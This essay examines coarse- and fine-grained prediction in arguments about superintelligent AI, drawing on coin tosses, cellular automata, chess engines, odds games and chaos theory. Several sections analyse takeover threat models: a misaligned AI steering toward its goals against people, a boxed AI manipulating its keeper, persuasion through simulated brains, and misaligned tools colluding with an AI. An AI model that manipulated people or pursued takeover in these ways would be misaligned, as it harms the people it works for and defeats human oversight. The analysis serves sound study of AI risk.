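# Coarse and fine predictability in arguments about future AI behavior

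## Predicting an outcome without predicting its details

Forecasts differ in how much detail they give. In January a meteorologist can say with near certainty that July in Chicago will be warmer than February, and cannot say whether it will rain there on July 14. The claim about rain is a fine-grained prediction: a forecast of the details, such as which move a player will make, which sentence a speaker will use or in what sequence events will happen. The claim about the warmer month is a coarse-grained prediction: a forecast of which broad class the outcome falls into, with no commitment about the details. Both terms are relative. (Rain on July 14 is itself a very coarse description of where an enormous number of droplets fall.)

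The distinction matters because many arguments about future AI make claims at both levels. One common argument concerns a misaligned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks and has goals or behavior its developers did not intend. According to this argument, nobody can foresee what such an AI would do, because that would take an equally capable mind, but we can foresee that the result would be bad for people. The two claims are consistent, because the first is about particular actions and the second is about a broad class of results. But the second doesn't follow from the first. The argument involves a change of level, a step from one level of detail to another, which is sound only if somebody gives a reason for it.

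### Coins and partitions

Every coarse prediction relies on a partition, which is a division of the possible outcomes into classes. If someone flips a fair coin 1,000 times, there are $2^{1000}$ possible sequences, about $10^{301}$, and each has probability $2^{-1000}$, so nobody is going to predict the exact sequence. A forecaster can instead group the sequences by their number of heads. That number has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000/4}$, or about 15.8, so the range from 450 to 550 heads extends more than three standard deviations to either side of 500, and the chance of landing in it is above 99.8%. The forecaster can be confident in this range while knowing nothing about any single flip, because nearly all of the sequences have close to half heads.

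How informative a coarse prediction is depends on how it groups the possible outcomes. For 1,000 fair coin flips, a forecast of 490 to 510 heads has about a 49% chance of being right, and a forecast of exactly 500 has about a 2.5% chance. A forecast of between 0 and 1,000 heads is certain to be right but worthless. A coarse outcome can also be unpredictable. If the forecast is only whether the number of heads will be even or odd, even someone who has seen the first 999 flips has a 50% chance of being right, because the answer depends on the last flip.

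It takes work to find out which partitions give predictable classes. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* looks for such partitions in a family of 256 very simple systems. Each is a row of cells holding 0 or 1, and at each step a fixed rule sets every cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbors. Some of these rules produce patterns so complicated that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to learn the state after a million steps is to run all million. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighboring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, and searched for a simpler rule that the symbols would obey. Rule 146, for instance, produces seemingly random patterns. But if each block of three cells is replaced with 1 when all three are 1, and with 0 otherwise, the resulting row follows rule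 128, which soon settles into a steady state.

They found some such coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules. This result is limited because a coarse version can be as complicated as the original, and it can also be trivial. Rule 110, for example, can perform any computation a computer can, but it never generates the block 01010. If one writes 1 for that block and 0 for all other blocks, the coarse forecast is all zeros after the first step. That forecast is accurate but gives almost no information about rule 110.

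Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, gives an exact condition for a good partition. Let $X$ be the full state of a system and $Z$ the class it falls into. The coarse level is self-contained if

$$I(X_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}}) = I(Z_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In words: someone who knows the whole detailed past can forecast the future class no better than someone who knows only the past classes. (The condition does not require that either of them forecast it well.) Rosas tested the idea on a Hopfield network, a grid of two-state units that stores patterns and settles toward one of them when started from a jumbled state. The network had 20 by 20 units and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Partitions that followed the symmetries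 of the stored patterns, such as "which letter, whatever its orientation", predicted their own state 250 steps later substantially better than random partitions with the same number of classes.

### Hayek and Jaynes

The distinction is older than the debate about AI. In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek used the term "pattern prediction" for a forecast of the kind of structure that will appear rather than of individual events. Economies and living things depend on more particular facts than anyone could collect, so Hayek thought pattern predictions were often the best a science of them could offer. His main example was the theory of evolution, which doesn't predict what species will exist in a million years but rules out some events, such as horses suddenly giving birth to winged foals.

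Pattern predictions are harder to test. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint of the essay, contrasts Hayek's position with the philosopher Karl Popper's preference for theories that are easy to refute. The claim that a planet's orbit is a circle is easier to refute than the claim that it is an ellipse, because fewer measurements can rule it out. Hayek was willing to accept theories that are harder to refute if they gave some understanding of complicated things. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, finds a further problem in Hayek's view: besides the missing data, the theory itself may be too loosely specified to yield a precise forecast. Both problems also arise when people try to work out what observation would count against a forecast about superintelligence.

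*Macroscopic Prediction* (Jaynes, 1985) explains why a forecaster can ignore some details. If a large-scale effect is reproducible, then "all microscopic details that were not reproduced, must be irrelevant" to predicting it. The physicist Edwin Jaynes presented this as a near-triviality that the literature had overlooked. *Inferential Scattering* (Jaynes, 1993) gives the example of heating a quart of water for the morning coffee. Predicting the temperature rise requires only the energy supplied and the heat capacity, although the pot's exact position and the number of molecules in it differ each time. In principle, the precise history of one morning's heating would narrow down the final arrangement of the molecules by a factor of about $e^{6.5 \times 10^{25}}$, compared with knowing only the final temperature. (The age of the universe in microseconds is about $e^{55}$.) None of that information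 helps predict how hot water behaves, because the water behaves the same way every morning even though the details of its heating differ.

This is a good argument, but it relies on having observed an event several times and noted what stayed the same. The arrival of a superintelligence has no precedent, so the case for ignoring its details has to come from knowing the mechanism that makes them irrelevant.

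### Four mechanisms

At least four mechanisms can make a coarse outcome predictable when the details are not. They fail under different conditions, so it matters which of them an argument relies on.

The coins are a case of averaging, in which many weakly related details cancel out. Strevens gives a less artificial example in *How Are the Sciences of Complex Systems Possible?* Suppose that each rabbit in a large population has a 25% chance of being eaten in a given month, that half of the survivors are female, and that each surviving female has two offspring on average. Nobody can say which rabbits the foxes will catch, but about 75 of every 100 will survive and produce about 75 young, so the population will grow by about 50% a month. Luck has a smaller proportional effect in larger populations.

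The calculation assumes that the rabbits' fates are independent, or close to it. Glue the 1,000 coins to a board, all the same way up, and toss the board: each coin still has an even chance of heads, and the chance of 450 to 550 heads is now zero. Much weaker links do damage too. If every pair of flips has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the number of heads is

$$\frac{n}{4}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right],$$

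and with $n = 1000$ a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 16 heads to about 52. The forecast of 450 to 550 heads then holds roughly two times in three.

National death counts show both conditions. The US had 2,854,838 deaths in 2019, only 15,633 more than the year before, according to *U.S. Life Expectancy Increased in 2019, Prior to the Pandemic* (2020), a release from CDC, the US public health agency. If deaths were independent, chance alone would change the total by something like 1,700 a year, so even this small rise probably reflects shared causes such as a growing and aging population. In 2020 the pandemic affected the whole population at once, and the count rose by 528,891 to 3,383,729, according to CDC's *Mortality in the United States, 2020*. A forecaster who relied on the steadiness of earlier years would have been wrong by hundreds of thousands of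 deaths, even with a population of 330 million to average over.

(There is a real puzzle about why averaging works as often as it does. Rabbits and foxes affect one another drastically, so independence looks like a false assumption, as Strevens points out, and yet the method succeeds across physics and population biology. Strevens's proposal, put informally to Marshall, in *bigger than chaos*, is that whatever makes individual fates so hard to foresee also helps to keep the overall rates stable.)

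An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system ends up in from many different starting points. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl will come to rest at the bottom. Its path depends on where it is released and on every scratch in the surface, but friction drains its energy and there is only one place to stop. This kind of prediction doesn't require large numbers and works for a single marble. If there are several resting places, as in an egg carton, the marble will certainly end up in one of them, but predicting which one requires knowing the starting point. The Hopfield network is similar. Under the right conditions, we can safely predict that it will settle on a stored pattern, but to predict that it will settle on the letter J, we need to know how closely the starting state resembled each of the stored patterns. An attractor can also disappear when conditions change. Jaynes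 notes that the mathematical conditions for a stable equilibrium can fail at critical points, where a substance changes phase or one stable state splits into two.

In steering, an agent or device corrects deviations from a target. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room near 20°C all winter, though nobody could write out the heater's schedule in advance, because it depends on the wind and on who leaves the door open. The result resembles averaging, and Strevens remarks that tossed coins behave as though nature were aiming at 50% heads, "but only as though". Disturbing the two processes shows the difference. If someone opens a window, the heater runs longer and the room returns to 20°C. If the first 60 flips all come up heads, later flips don't compensate, and the expected total for 1,000 flips rises to 530 heads.

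Steering is the mechanism that matters most for arguments about capable agents. It underlies what writers on AI call Vingean uncertainty, in which a forecaster is less sure of a smarter agent's actions but surer of their result. Steering fails if the agent is too weak for the disturbance, as when the heater can't keep up on the coldest night of the year. It also fails as a basis for forecasting if the forecaster doesn't know the target. Even a guest who trusts the thermostat can't predict the temperature without seeing the dial, only that it will stay steady.

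Selection makes outcomes predictable by removing variants that lack some trait, or by copying them less. In the sooty forests of nineteenth-century England, for example, dark moths replaced light ones. Strevens, talking to Marshall, observes that a good explanation of this leaves out which particular moths were eaten, where and when, and cites only what affected the rates of death and reproduction, especially how a moth's color affected its risk of being eaten. Someone who knew those rates in advance could have predicted that dark moths would take over without being able to predict the fate of any particular moth. But this prediction requires that the dark variant already exists, is heritable, and is carried by enough moths, and that the soot remains. While a variant is rare, it can die out by chance even if it is advantageous. By the standard approximation in population genetics, a single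 new mutant that reproduces 1% better than its rivals has only about a 2% chance of ever taking over.

### Three faulty changes of level

When none of these mechanisms (or some other good reason) backs a change of level, the argument can go wrong in three ways.

An outcome can be predictable even when its details are not. Some arguments about AI assume otherwise: "nobody can foresee what such a system would do, so nobody can say whether it would be dangerous". Israeli and Goldenfeld address the same inference in physics, where people conclude that complex systems are inherently unpredictable because some processes have no shortcuts. They reply that this assumes a prediction needs infinite precision, which usually nobody wants. Coin tosses show that the inference fails as a general rule, since the share of heads in many tosses is predictable even though each toss is not. But sometimes the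 outcome does depend on the details, as when the question is whether the number of heads is even or odd. Societies may often be like this. Jaynes remarked that we feel we understand the motives of individual people, yet the economy they make up bewilders us. Nineteenth-century statisticians hoped for a "social physics" after finding that rates of marriage, suicide and undeliverable letters hardly changed from year to year. Strevens calls that hope premature and leaves open whether some social systems have any statistical trends at all. Someone who says that an outcome is unknowable therefore needs to explain how it depends on the unknown details.

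Another error is to treat a specific outcome as predictable because a broader one is. The specific outcome can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it, and it may be far less probable. In 1,000 fair coin tosses, the chance of 450 to 550 heads is 99.8%, but the chance of exactly 500 is 2.5%. The error is easier to make with verbal claims than with coin tosses. "The system will get what it wants" can turn into "the system will take over the power grid", and a forecast of great change can become a forecast of great harm and then of extinction, without any new evidence. The narrower claim may be right, but it needs support beyond the evidence for the broader one.

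The last error is to infer confidence about the outcome from ignorance of the details. In the AI version, a bad outcome is nearly certain because nobody knows what goals a superintelligence would have and most conceivable goals would be bad for people. The coin argument has the same form, but it is sound because we know that the coin is fair and that the flips are independent. Suppose instead that the coin may be biased and we have no idea how, so that every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" seems equally likely. Then every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely too, and the chance of 450 to 550 heads falls from above 99.8% to about 10%.

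Jaynes defended predicting whichever final state can come about in the most ways, given what one knows, a rule that looks like permission to argue from ignorance. It works extremely well in thermodynamics because the counts differ by factors like the one for the coffee water, so only an astronomically large error in the weighting would matter. A reader's notes on the paper, *An Undergraduate Reading Of*, include the qualification that other fields can't expect such ratios and may need more information to compensate. For an AI system's goals, the missing information is how training selects among conceivable goals, and whether it does so in anything like equal proportions.

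## A chess engine that wins by moves nobody can predict

In the 1960s the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence. He then tried something like the obvious sequel, a story about the first amplified human, but the editor John Campbell turned it down with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can make a character seem a bit cleverer than the author, for instance by spending a week on a reply that the character gives at once. But the character can't have an idea that the author never has, so nobody can write out in detail what a far more intelligent being would think and do. Vinge came to believe that anyone forecasting a world with such beings faces the same difficulty.

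Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, argues that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Suppose you knew where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move in every position. You could then play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. If you can't play that well, there must be positions in which you don't know where Deep Blue would move. The same goes for Deep Blue's programmers, none of whom played chess at Kasparov's level.

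The principle doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe because, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, people can play that game perfectly, which leaves a more intelligent player no better moves to find. It also covers only predictions made without a machine's help. One reader of *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict every move. That's true in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

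The principle also concerns predicting every move. Any beginner can predict that Deep Blue will recapture a queen, but even someone who could predict 95% of its moves, with independent errors, would have only about a 13% chance of getting 40 in a row right.

The result of the game is still easy to predict if the program is strong enough, which makes chess a clear case of Vingean uncertainty.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

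Vingean uncertainty looks paradoxical because the moves of a game determine its result. Suppose you assign a probability to every legal move before each of Deep Blue's moves, and another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. If you gave a knight sacrifice a 10% chance, RandomBlue plays it 10% of the time. In every position, your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players. But you would expect Deep Blue to have a good chance against Kasparov and RandomBlue to lose badly.

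In the extreme case, you know only the rules of chess, so you give each of White's 20 possible first moves a 5% chance and treat all legal moves as equally likely at every later turn. Those forecasts are well calibrated, since exactly one of the 20 first moves will occur, which is 5% of them. RandomBlue then moves completely at random.

The two players differ in how their choice of a move depends on whether the move is any good, which is something you can't fully judge. Take the knight sacrifice, and suppose you think there is a 10% chance that it is sound, meaning that it leads to a winning position. Suppose also that Deep Blue will play it if it is sound and won't if it isn't. Then the probability that Deep Blue plays it is

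$$(1 \times 0.1) + (0 \times 0.9) = 0.1.$$

RandomBlue plays it with probability 0.1 whether it is sound or not, so for RandomBlue the sum is

$$(0.1 \times 0.1) + (0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.1.$$

The totals are the same. But if Deep Blue plays the sacrifice, the move is sound and Deep Blue's opponent is in more trouble than you thought, whereas if RandomBlue plays it, there is still a 90% chance that it is a blunder. Even a 5% chance of a losing blunder at each turn would give RandomBlue about an 87% chance of making at least one in 40 moves.

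All this depends on your not being logically omniscient, meaning that you don't know everything that follows from what you know. The rules of chess determine whether the sacrifice is sound, and someone who could trace all the consequences of those rules and of Deep Blue's program would know Deep Blue's next move. That person would give one move a probability of 1 and the rest 0, and a RandomBlue built on those probabilities would play exactly like Deep Blue. The rest of us base our beliefs about the result on evidence that Deep Blue's program selects moves in order to win and does so well. We can't derive those beliefs from our beliefs about the individual moves.

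In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves and would predict the same move from either in any position. His belief consists of assigning more probability to the class of final positions in which Kasparov has won. He compares this to riding to the airport with a friend driving in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can predict the arrival without being able to predict any of the turns. To do so, the passenger needs to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city well enough, but doesn't need to know the route or even where the ride starts.

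A commenter on a later reposting of the essay objected that coin tosses show the same pattern, and nobody thinks a coin is intelligent. The objection is correct, so the pattern alone is not a sign of intelligence. But unlike the coin, the friend is steering, and will take another road if the police have closed a bridge.

### How sure the forecast can be

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. A player with rating $R_A$ has an expected score against a player with rating $R_B$ of

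$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. In Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town player puts his chances against a visiting International Master at 40%. (International Master is the title below grandmaster.) A neighbor looks up the numbers and tells him that to have such odds against a rating of 2,400 he would need a rating of 2,330, which he plainly doesn't have. With a gap of 400 points the weaker player's expected score is about 0.09, and with 800 points it is about 0.01. With 1,600 points it is

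$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{4}} \approx 0.0001,$$

or one win in 10,000 games. Lists of engine ratings put Stockfish, a free program and one of the strongest, at around 3,600. So 1,600 points is roughly its lead over a strong club player with a rating of 2,000. (The comparison is loose, because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.)

The figure is an extrapolation, since nobody has played the 10,000 games. It relies on chess results being mostly transitive, as a character in the story explains. If Ann usually beats Bob and Bob usually beats Carol, Ann will probably beat Carol, so small gaps in skill can be combined to estimate large ones. But at probabilities this low, the engine is probably more likely to lose because its computer crashes than because its opponent plays well.

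The forecast doesn't require the engine to be better at every part of the game. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish evaluates as winning because it has more pieces, although the extra pieces don't help and the game is a draw. A beginner can understand some of these positions, but Stockfish can still beat any human.

### Games at odds

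The Elo formula applies to games that start from the normal, roughly equal position. In a game at odds, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. These games test steering well because they show how large a disadvantage skill can overcome.

In November 2025, a group of players in Jerusalem tested chess players' decades-old assumption that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game. They played Leela, a version of the engine Leela Chess Zero adapted for odds games. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela won 18 of the 31 games it played without a rook, drew 8 and lost 5. Against opponents with an average rating of 2,166, that score corresponds to a rating of 2,321 under the Elo formula. Leela is therefore still a strong player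 without a rook, but its wins are far less certain than they would be with all its pieces, when it would almost always win.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a larger handicap. On the chess website Lichess, Leela gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights, and its operators offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games.

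| Opponents | Leela's handicap | Human's time | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 71% of 31 games |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 75% of 59 games |
| Strong titled players on Lichess | Queen for knight | About 3 minutes | Over 86% of 300 games |
| Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 41% of 34 games |

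Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, was the only one to win the prize, and only after the operators had allowed an extra second per move. Beating Leela usually took more than 70 moves, so this added over a minute to a three-minute allowance.

Time matters at rook odds too. Leela's results correspond to a rating of about 2,900 in blitz but about 2,300 in slow games. Part of that gap may come from the opponents. Leela tends to accept early draws when the opening has gone badly, and weaker players take them, which lowers its rating against weaker fields. Moving first also makes a measurable difference. When Leela starts without a queen, a human breaks even at a Lichess blitz rating of 2,767 if Leela has White and 2,607 if it has Black, according to *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025).

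*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of Leela's games at many handicaps, suggests that Leela's online results overstate its strength. People who start winning tend to stop or move on to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing stay interested, and many players copy Leela's fast pace although they have time to think. The tournament in Jerusalem had stricter conditions, with prize money for wins and draws and precautions against cheating. Its result still surprised people, as did a match at rook odds that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, lost by 9.5 to 4.5. Nakamura had expected the extra rook to make more of a difference, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

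Leela succeeds at odds partly because its developers trained it against a model of how humans play, so it steers toward positions in which humans make mistakes. Ordinary engines do much worse at large odds because they choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply, and against perfect replies a side without its queen has no good moves. How big a handicap an agent can overcome therefore depends on how well it can exploit its particular opponent.

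The forecast that the engine will win thus becomes less certain as its handicap grows. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games its engine would score 50% without a rook against a player rated about 2,400, and without a knight against one rated about 2,600. Against a beginner it would still be the overwhelming favorite. But no amount of skill lets a player with only a king win, whoever the opponent is. Anyone who argues from chess to a conflict between people and an AI needs to say how large the AI's initial disadvantage would be, and chess gives no way to compare the loss of a rook with, say, human control of the electricity supply.

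### The Stockfish argument and Barnett's questions

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from chess to AI in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that they couldn't predict Stockfish 17's moves but could easily predict that it would beat them. Likewise, they argue, as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward.

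Like the coin tosses, the chess engine shows that unpredictable steps can lead to a predictable result. But the example doesn't help us work out what the result will be, because in chess we already know that the engine will win.

Matthew Barnett, who has worked on AI forecasting, made this kind of point in 2024, in the discussion under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work.) He had doubted MIRI's claim that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps toward them, and another participant asked why he didn't accept the Stockfish example. Barnett called the analogy "dramatically underspecified" and asked what several features of a chess game were supposed to correspond to in the real world.

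Chess is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Predicting that Stockfish will get what it is aiming for is therefore the same as predicting that the human will lose. Barnett asked why creating an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human breadth of ability, would put people in a zero-sum game with it. If the two sides' interests overlap, the AI can succeed without people losing.

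Defenders of the analogy can reply that usable energy is finite, so whatever an AI takes for its own purposes is no longer available for ours. This means that we would compete with the AI, but competitors can also share interests. Two countries that compete for oil may both want to avoid a war. To show that the game is zero-sum, defenders need a further premise, such as that the AI wants unlimited energy and places no value on human life. Even in chess, someone whose only goal is to capture three of Stockfish's pawns can often do it, although that would be little comfort if losing the game meant losing everything else.

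Barnett also asked why there would be two players, with all of humanity on one side and all the AGIs on the other. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory also objects to picturing a battle between AIs and humans, because humans, unlike chess players, can and will use every tool they have. In chess terms, Stockfish would then face a person with a copy of Stockfish, and the 1,600-point gap would disappear. This is a serious objection, but it assumes that the tools are about as capable as the opposing AI and do what their users want. If people's most capable tools were misaligned and cooperated with the AI, there might still be two sides.

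It is also uncertain whether the AI wants to win. Barnett noted that it might not be an agent, or might be one that doesn't want this type of outcome. Deep Blue's programmers had no such doubts, because they wrote the criterion it used to choose its moves. Developers of current AI systems train them instead of writing their goals by hand, and can't be sure what goals, if any, the training has produced. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and survival. If this is correct, it would make up for some of the missing knowledge about an AI's goals.

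Barnett's remaining question was what "winning" means. The rules of chess define which final positions count as a win, but for an AI, winning might mean having more resources than people have or killing everyone. The Stockfish argument is equally compatible with both outcomes, though they would be very different for people.

The replies to Barnett in the thread dealt less with these questions than with other examples of predictable endpoints and whether MIRI's view is testable. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who thinks an outcome about as bad as extinction is more likely than not, reported on a later conversation with Barnett about testability. Kokotajlo held that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If "AI will cause a catastrophe" and "it won't" predict the same events for the next few years, then neither is more testable than the other, and people who favor the second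 should say that their prior beliefs are the reason. That seems right, but it doesn't supply the missing rules of the game. Barnett accepted that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he rejected the much stronger claim that doom is over 80% likely this century without a global pause.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tries to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. He argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

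This is Vinge's Principle without its conditions, and the proof fails without them. Stockfish, running on a single processor with a fixed limit on its search, gives the same move every time in the same position. Someone with an identical copy can therefore predict every move it makes and still be a terrible chess player. To conclude that a person who can predict the engine's decisions is as smart as the engine, we have to assume that the person predicts them unaided and fast enough to act on them.

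With that assumption the proof works, but it shows only that the person would get at least one decision wrong, because the contradiction arises only if they can predict all of them. The proof is consistent with someone predicting 95% of Deep Blue's moves, or correctly predicting that a superintelligence trying to answer an arithmetic question truthfully would get it right.

Yampolskiy accepts that much remains predictable. Deep Blue's developers knew that it would try to win. Statistical prediction can do better than chance, and a coarse description of a system can be predictable when a detailed one isn't. For this last point, he cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on cellular automata. He also thinks that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, a stronger claim than most defenders of instrumental convergence make.

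His review of the literature also includes the prediction that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. This is about as certain as the chemistry behind it, and it requires no knowledge of the agent's goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested more ambitiously that the values of the people who create the first superintelligence may define a small number of attractors, and that the world will probably settle into one of them. To predict which one, we would need to know whose values the system ends up with, and the suggestion depends on its creators being able to give it their values.

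Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". But the proof is about a system's specific actions, and it doesn't show that we can't predict whether those actions will be safe. Nobody can predict all of Stockfish's moves, but anyone can predict that they will be legal, because (bugs aside) the program considers only legal moves. Yampolskiy also mentions Rice's theorem, which shows that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given nontrivial behavior. Engineers can still sometimes prove that one particular program behaves as required, especially if they designed it with the proof in mind. "Safe" is much harder to define than "legal", and perhaps nobody will ever prove that a general AI is safe, but the unpredictability of its exact actions won't be the reason.

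## A pinball machine and the limits that chaos sets

Chess suits planners because it has no measurement error. A bishop on c4 is exactly on c4 and stays there until it is moved or captured, so an engine can look as far ahead as its computing time permits. In most of the physical world, a planner has to start from slightly wrong measurements. In a chaotic system, those errors grow until the forecast is useless, which has led some writers to ask whether chaos limits what even a superintelligence could do.

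### How errors grow

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, so its present state determines its future. But it also shows sensitive dependence on initial conditions: two almost identical starting states lead to very different later ones. A simple example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) is the logistic map, a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next. One chaotic version of it is

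$$x_{\text{next}} = 4x(1-x).$$

If you start at 0.20, the next five values are 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82 and 0.59. If you start at 0.21, they are 0.66, 0.89, 0.38, 0.94 and 0.21. After five steps, the difference has grown from 0.01 to almost 0.4.

While an error is small, it grows exponentially on average. An initial error $\delta$ becomes about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after time $t$, where $\lambda$ is a property of the system called the Lyapunov exponent. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of $\Delta$, the forecast is good until

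$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

In this version of the logistic map, errors double at each step on average, so $\lambda = \ln 2$. Someone who knows the starting value to within $10^{-10}$ and wants to stay within 0.1 of the truth can forecast about 30 steps. Measuring the start a thousand times more accurately adds only ten more. As Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, point out, the prediction time depends mostly on $\lambda$ and only very weakly on the initial error. (The formula assumes small errors and a typical rate of growth. Much of their review deals with systems, such as turbulent fluids, that need something more refined.)

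### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied this reasoning to an idealized game of pinball. A ball moves without friction on a flat board among three round disks, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm and a gap $L$ of 5 cm to its neighbors. The ball bounces off the disks without losing speed, and the player tries to launch it so that it stays among them for as long as possible.

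Suppose two possible paths of the ball are parallel and a tiny distance $d$ apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it where its surface faces in slightly different directions. These directions differ by an angle of $d/R$ if the hit is head-on, and by more if it is glancing. The bounce doubles the difference, so by the time the two paths have crossed the 5 cm to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

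$$\frac{2L}{R}\, d = 5d.$$

After 12 collisions the error has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million. An error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ m, has become 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path leads to the center of a disk, the other misses it. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would let us predict $\ln 1000 / \ln 5$, or about four, more collisions.

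| Initial error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3 |
| 0.0001 mm | 8 |
| $10^{-10}$ m (an atom) | 12 |
| $10^{-17}$ m | 22 |

Heninger says Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from knowing the ball's initial position more precisely than the width of an atom, but that isn't right for something as heavy as a pinball. By a rough calculation, the principle alone would allow an 80-gram ball an initial error of around $10^{-17}$ m, the last row of the table. The ball and the disks consist of jiggling atoms, though, so the width of an atom is still a generous limit in practice. The correction also makes little difference, since an error ten million times smaller would let us predict only ten more bounces.

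### The AI stories that chaos affects

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. Such a mind might have little advantage over people at a task because people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is too hard for anyone, even a superintelligence, to do well. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos lets us prove that some predictions are too hard in this sense, and that intelligence therefore brings diminishing returns wherever success depends on them.

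Heninger and Johnson's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) lists the arguments about AI that this affects. The clearest case is a story in which an AI locked in a box makes a remark to its keeper, who uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, and so on through a chain of events that no human could follow, until factories exist that can kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because at some point the chain would pass through something chaotic. Heninger and Johnson call the story ridiculous but admit that few people's worries depend on it.

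A more important case is manipulation by a superintelligence, which might simulate a person's brain, try thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that worked. Heninger and Johnson reply that errors in a simulation of chaotic neurons typically become large in less than a second, so even the best possible copy would soon diverge from the original. They think this also weakens threats to torture simulated copies of someone and makes brain simulation less convincing as proof that human-level AI is feasible.

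There is good evidence that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically in the laboratory, but the evidence for chaos in whole brains is much weaker. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or just noise. Even if neurons are unpredictable, it doesn't follow that people can't be manipulated, because a manipulator seldom needs to predict the details. A con artist can't predict a victim's next sentence, only that enough victims will pay. Heninger and Johnson accept that much human behavior is predictable, and suspect that rules of thumb predict it better than a simulation would. They find it plausible that the ceiling on persuasion is fairly low, but they hadn't yet made the obvious check of how well the most capable human brainwashers do.

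Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had suggested that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, so people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI. Heninger and Johnson think this is unlikely, because many things that people do badly don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence still helps somewhat where there is chaos.

### A ceiling that people share

A common reply to this argument is that if planning requires prediction and chaos prevents prediction, then people can't plan either, yet they have built cities and gone to the moon. One reader of the newsletter Understanding AI argued that a superintelligence might be to a human as a human is to a squirrel, and that chaos limits both humans and squirrels.

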